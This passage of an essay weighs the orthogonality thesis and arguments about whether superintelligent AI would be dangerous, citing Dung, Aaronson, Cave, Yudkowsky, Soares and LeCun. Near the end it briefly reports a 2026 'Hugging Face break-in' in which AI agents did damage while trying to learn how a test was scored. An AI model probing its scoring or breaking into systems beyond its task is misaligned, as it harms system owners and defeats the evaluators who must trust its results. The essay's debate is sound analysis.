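In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2024) replies that AlphaGo+++ could have both kinds of thought and still be dangerous. Dung argues that the orthogonality thesis requires only that a superintelligence usually has no reason to change its goals. The system could still understand morality and be able to reconsider those goals. A footballer who wants his team to win has a reason not to start supporting the other side, because his own team would then be more likely to lose. Similarly, AlphaGo+++ could understand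 that killing is wrong, but if winning at Go is its only final goal, that knowledge gives it no reason to care.

Dung's reply answers the claim that the argument is invalid, because a single general intelligence can now appear in both premises. It is less successful at showing how a real AI would behave. A system whose only final goal is to win at Go is an extreme case. People have many conflicting goals and often revise one in light of another. An AI trained on human writing and many tasks might be more like a person in this respect than like a perfect Go player. Dung claims only that the reasoning holds in most situations, and he calls his positive case for the thesis tentative.

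The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also doubts that great intelligence would leave an AI's goals unchanged. He accepts that a paperclip-making AI could master moral philosophy and never question its goal, but he doesn't think this is obvious. He points out that the best scholars despised Hitler, while most of those who supported the Nazis were mediocre, with exceptions such as the physicist Werner Heisenberg. Dung mentions the same history as a reason to think that intelligence and moral insight go together.

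The history is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the outstanding scientists who left Germany were Jewish and didn't need exceptional moral insight to oppose a government that was persecuting them. They were also human, so their intelligence could draw on sympathies that most people have. The essay *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, which quotes Aaronson, argues that moral facts exist and that a sufficiently rational AI would discover and act on them. It nevertheless gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of nearly 50% and puts the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8%, so someone can doubt the thesis and still think the danger is serious.

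Müller and Cannon also conclude that a highly capable instrumental AI could do significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls "savant" AI, which is far better than humans at some things and far worse at others. A savant that was brilliant at breaking into computers but poor at moral reflection could be a threat without being superintelligent.

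### Why people hold the belief and whether it is true

The philosopher Stephen Cave suggests that people who grew up with the idea that the cleverest have a right to rule will naturally dread a machine cleverer than they are. In *Intelligence: A History* (2017) and a 2020 conference paper, he describes how people in the West have used claims about intelligence to justify ruling others. Aristotle thought that men with superior reason should govern and that some people were slaves by nature. European colonisers said similar things about the peoples they conquered, and in the twentieth century American officials used intelligence tests to help decide whom to sterilise.

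Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety*, a 2017 essay by a psychologist, traces the fear to evolution instead. Unfamiliar people were often dangerous to our ancestors, so natural selection favoured wariness of any sign of an unknown mind, especially a capable one. Finding a sophisticated weapon on the ground was more alarming than finding a fishing pole. The psychologist thinks this explains why aliens and ghosts in stories usually mean us harm, though nobody has a good reason to expect it.

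Both accounts could be correct and AI could still be dangerous. A man may fear a particular dog because another dog bit him in childhood. That explains his fear, but someone would have to look at this dog to find out whether it bites.

The origin of a belief does matter when the belief is the only evidence. If people feel uneasy about AI just because they distrust clever outsiders, the number of uneasy people is not evidence about AI. Hawking's fear is not much evidence by itself either, despite his fame, but his argument about the ants is as good or bad as if anyone else had made it. Psychological explanations also apply to people on both sides. Someone who feels sure that an intelligent machine would be kind may believe this because of a halo effect.

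The Quillette essay does offer some evidence about intelligence itself. Pandas and sloths are cleverer than wasps but less aggressive, and people have bred dogs to be both trainable and tame. These examples are good evidence against the view that intelligence makes animals violent, but a weak reply to Hawking, whose dam builder does harm without being violent. Humans, the most intelligent species on earth, have driven many others to extinction, often by clearing land for farms.

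An online satire applies the fear of intelligence to people. The satirist pretends to argue that clever people can fool us and must secretly want to rule us, since anyone with their brains would. Reading makes people cleverer, so by the same logic it is dangerous too, and the only safe course is to restrict it. The satirist mentions that the Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, persecuted people for wearing glasses.

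The satire effectively criticizes the assumption that anyone able to deceive will want to, as does Yudkowsky's cheesecake example. But someone can reject the satire's conclusion about people and still worry about AI. We know from long experience that most clever people don't try to enslave their neighbours. They have roughly the same needs and feelings as everyone else, and other people of similar ability can usually stop those who turn out badly. None of this is certain for a new kind of machine. The satire is more convincing as a warning about remedies, because a government that treats intelligence as the enemy can do terrible harm.

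### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky has become much more pessimistic. His 2008 chapter described AI as both a danger and a possible solution to other dangers. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that if anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task, everyone on the planet will most likely die.

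The book's title resembles one of the arguments Yudkowsky once used to illustrate the cheesecake fallacy, that AI could destroy us and so we shouldn't build it. The book doesn't contradict his chapter, because he objected to that argument only when it gave no reason to expect the AI to destroy us. But the book's conclusion depends on how well it explains what goals such an AI would have.

LeCun still thinks that designers can control an AI's goals. In August 2025 he proposed building systems that can pursue only the objectives people give them, within fixed limits, and named submission to humans and empathy as two of the most important limits. In the coffee robot example, the penalty for touching the switch would be such a limit. He therefore takes the problem of goals seriously, but sees it as an engineering problem that people can solve.

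Soares was still warning of extinction in March 2026, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). That was four months before the Hugging Face break-in, and LeCun made his proposal even earlier, so neither statement can show whether the break-in changed anyone's mind.

Soares, LeCun and Pinker could each fit the break-in into his existing view. The agents did damage while trying to learn how a test was scored, which is what instrumental convergence would lead Soares to expect. LeCun could answer that he would not have built such a system, because nothing in the agents' design limited them to their assigned task. Pinker could add that people noticed the attack and investigated it. The three would disagree more clearly about a future case in which engineers had built in and tested such limits, and a much more capable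 system either kept to them or got around them.
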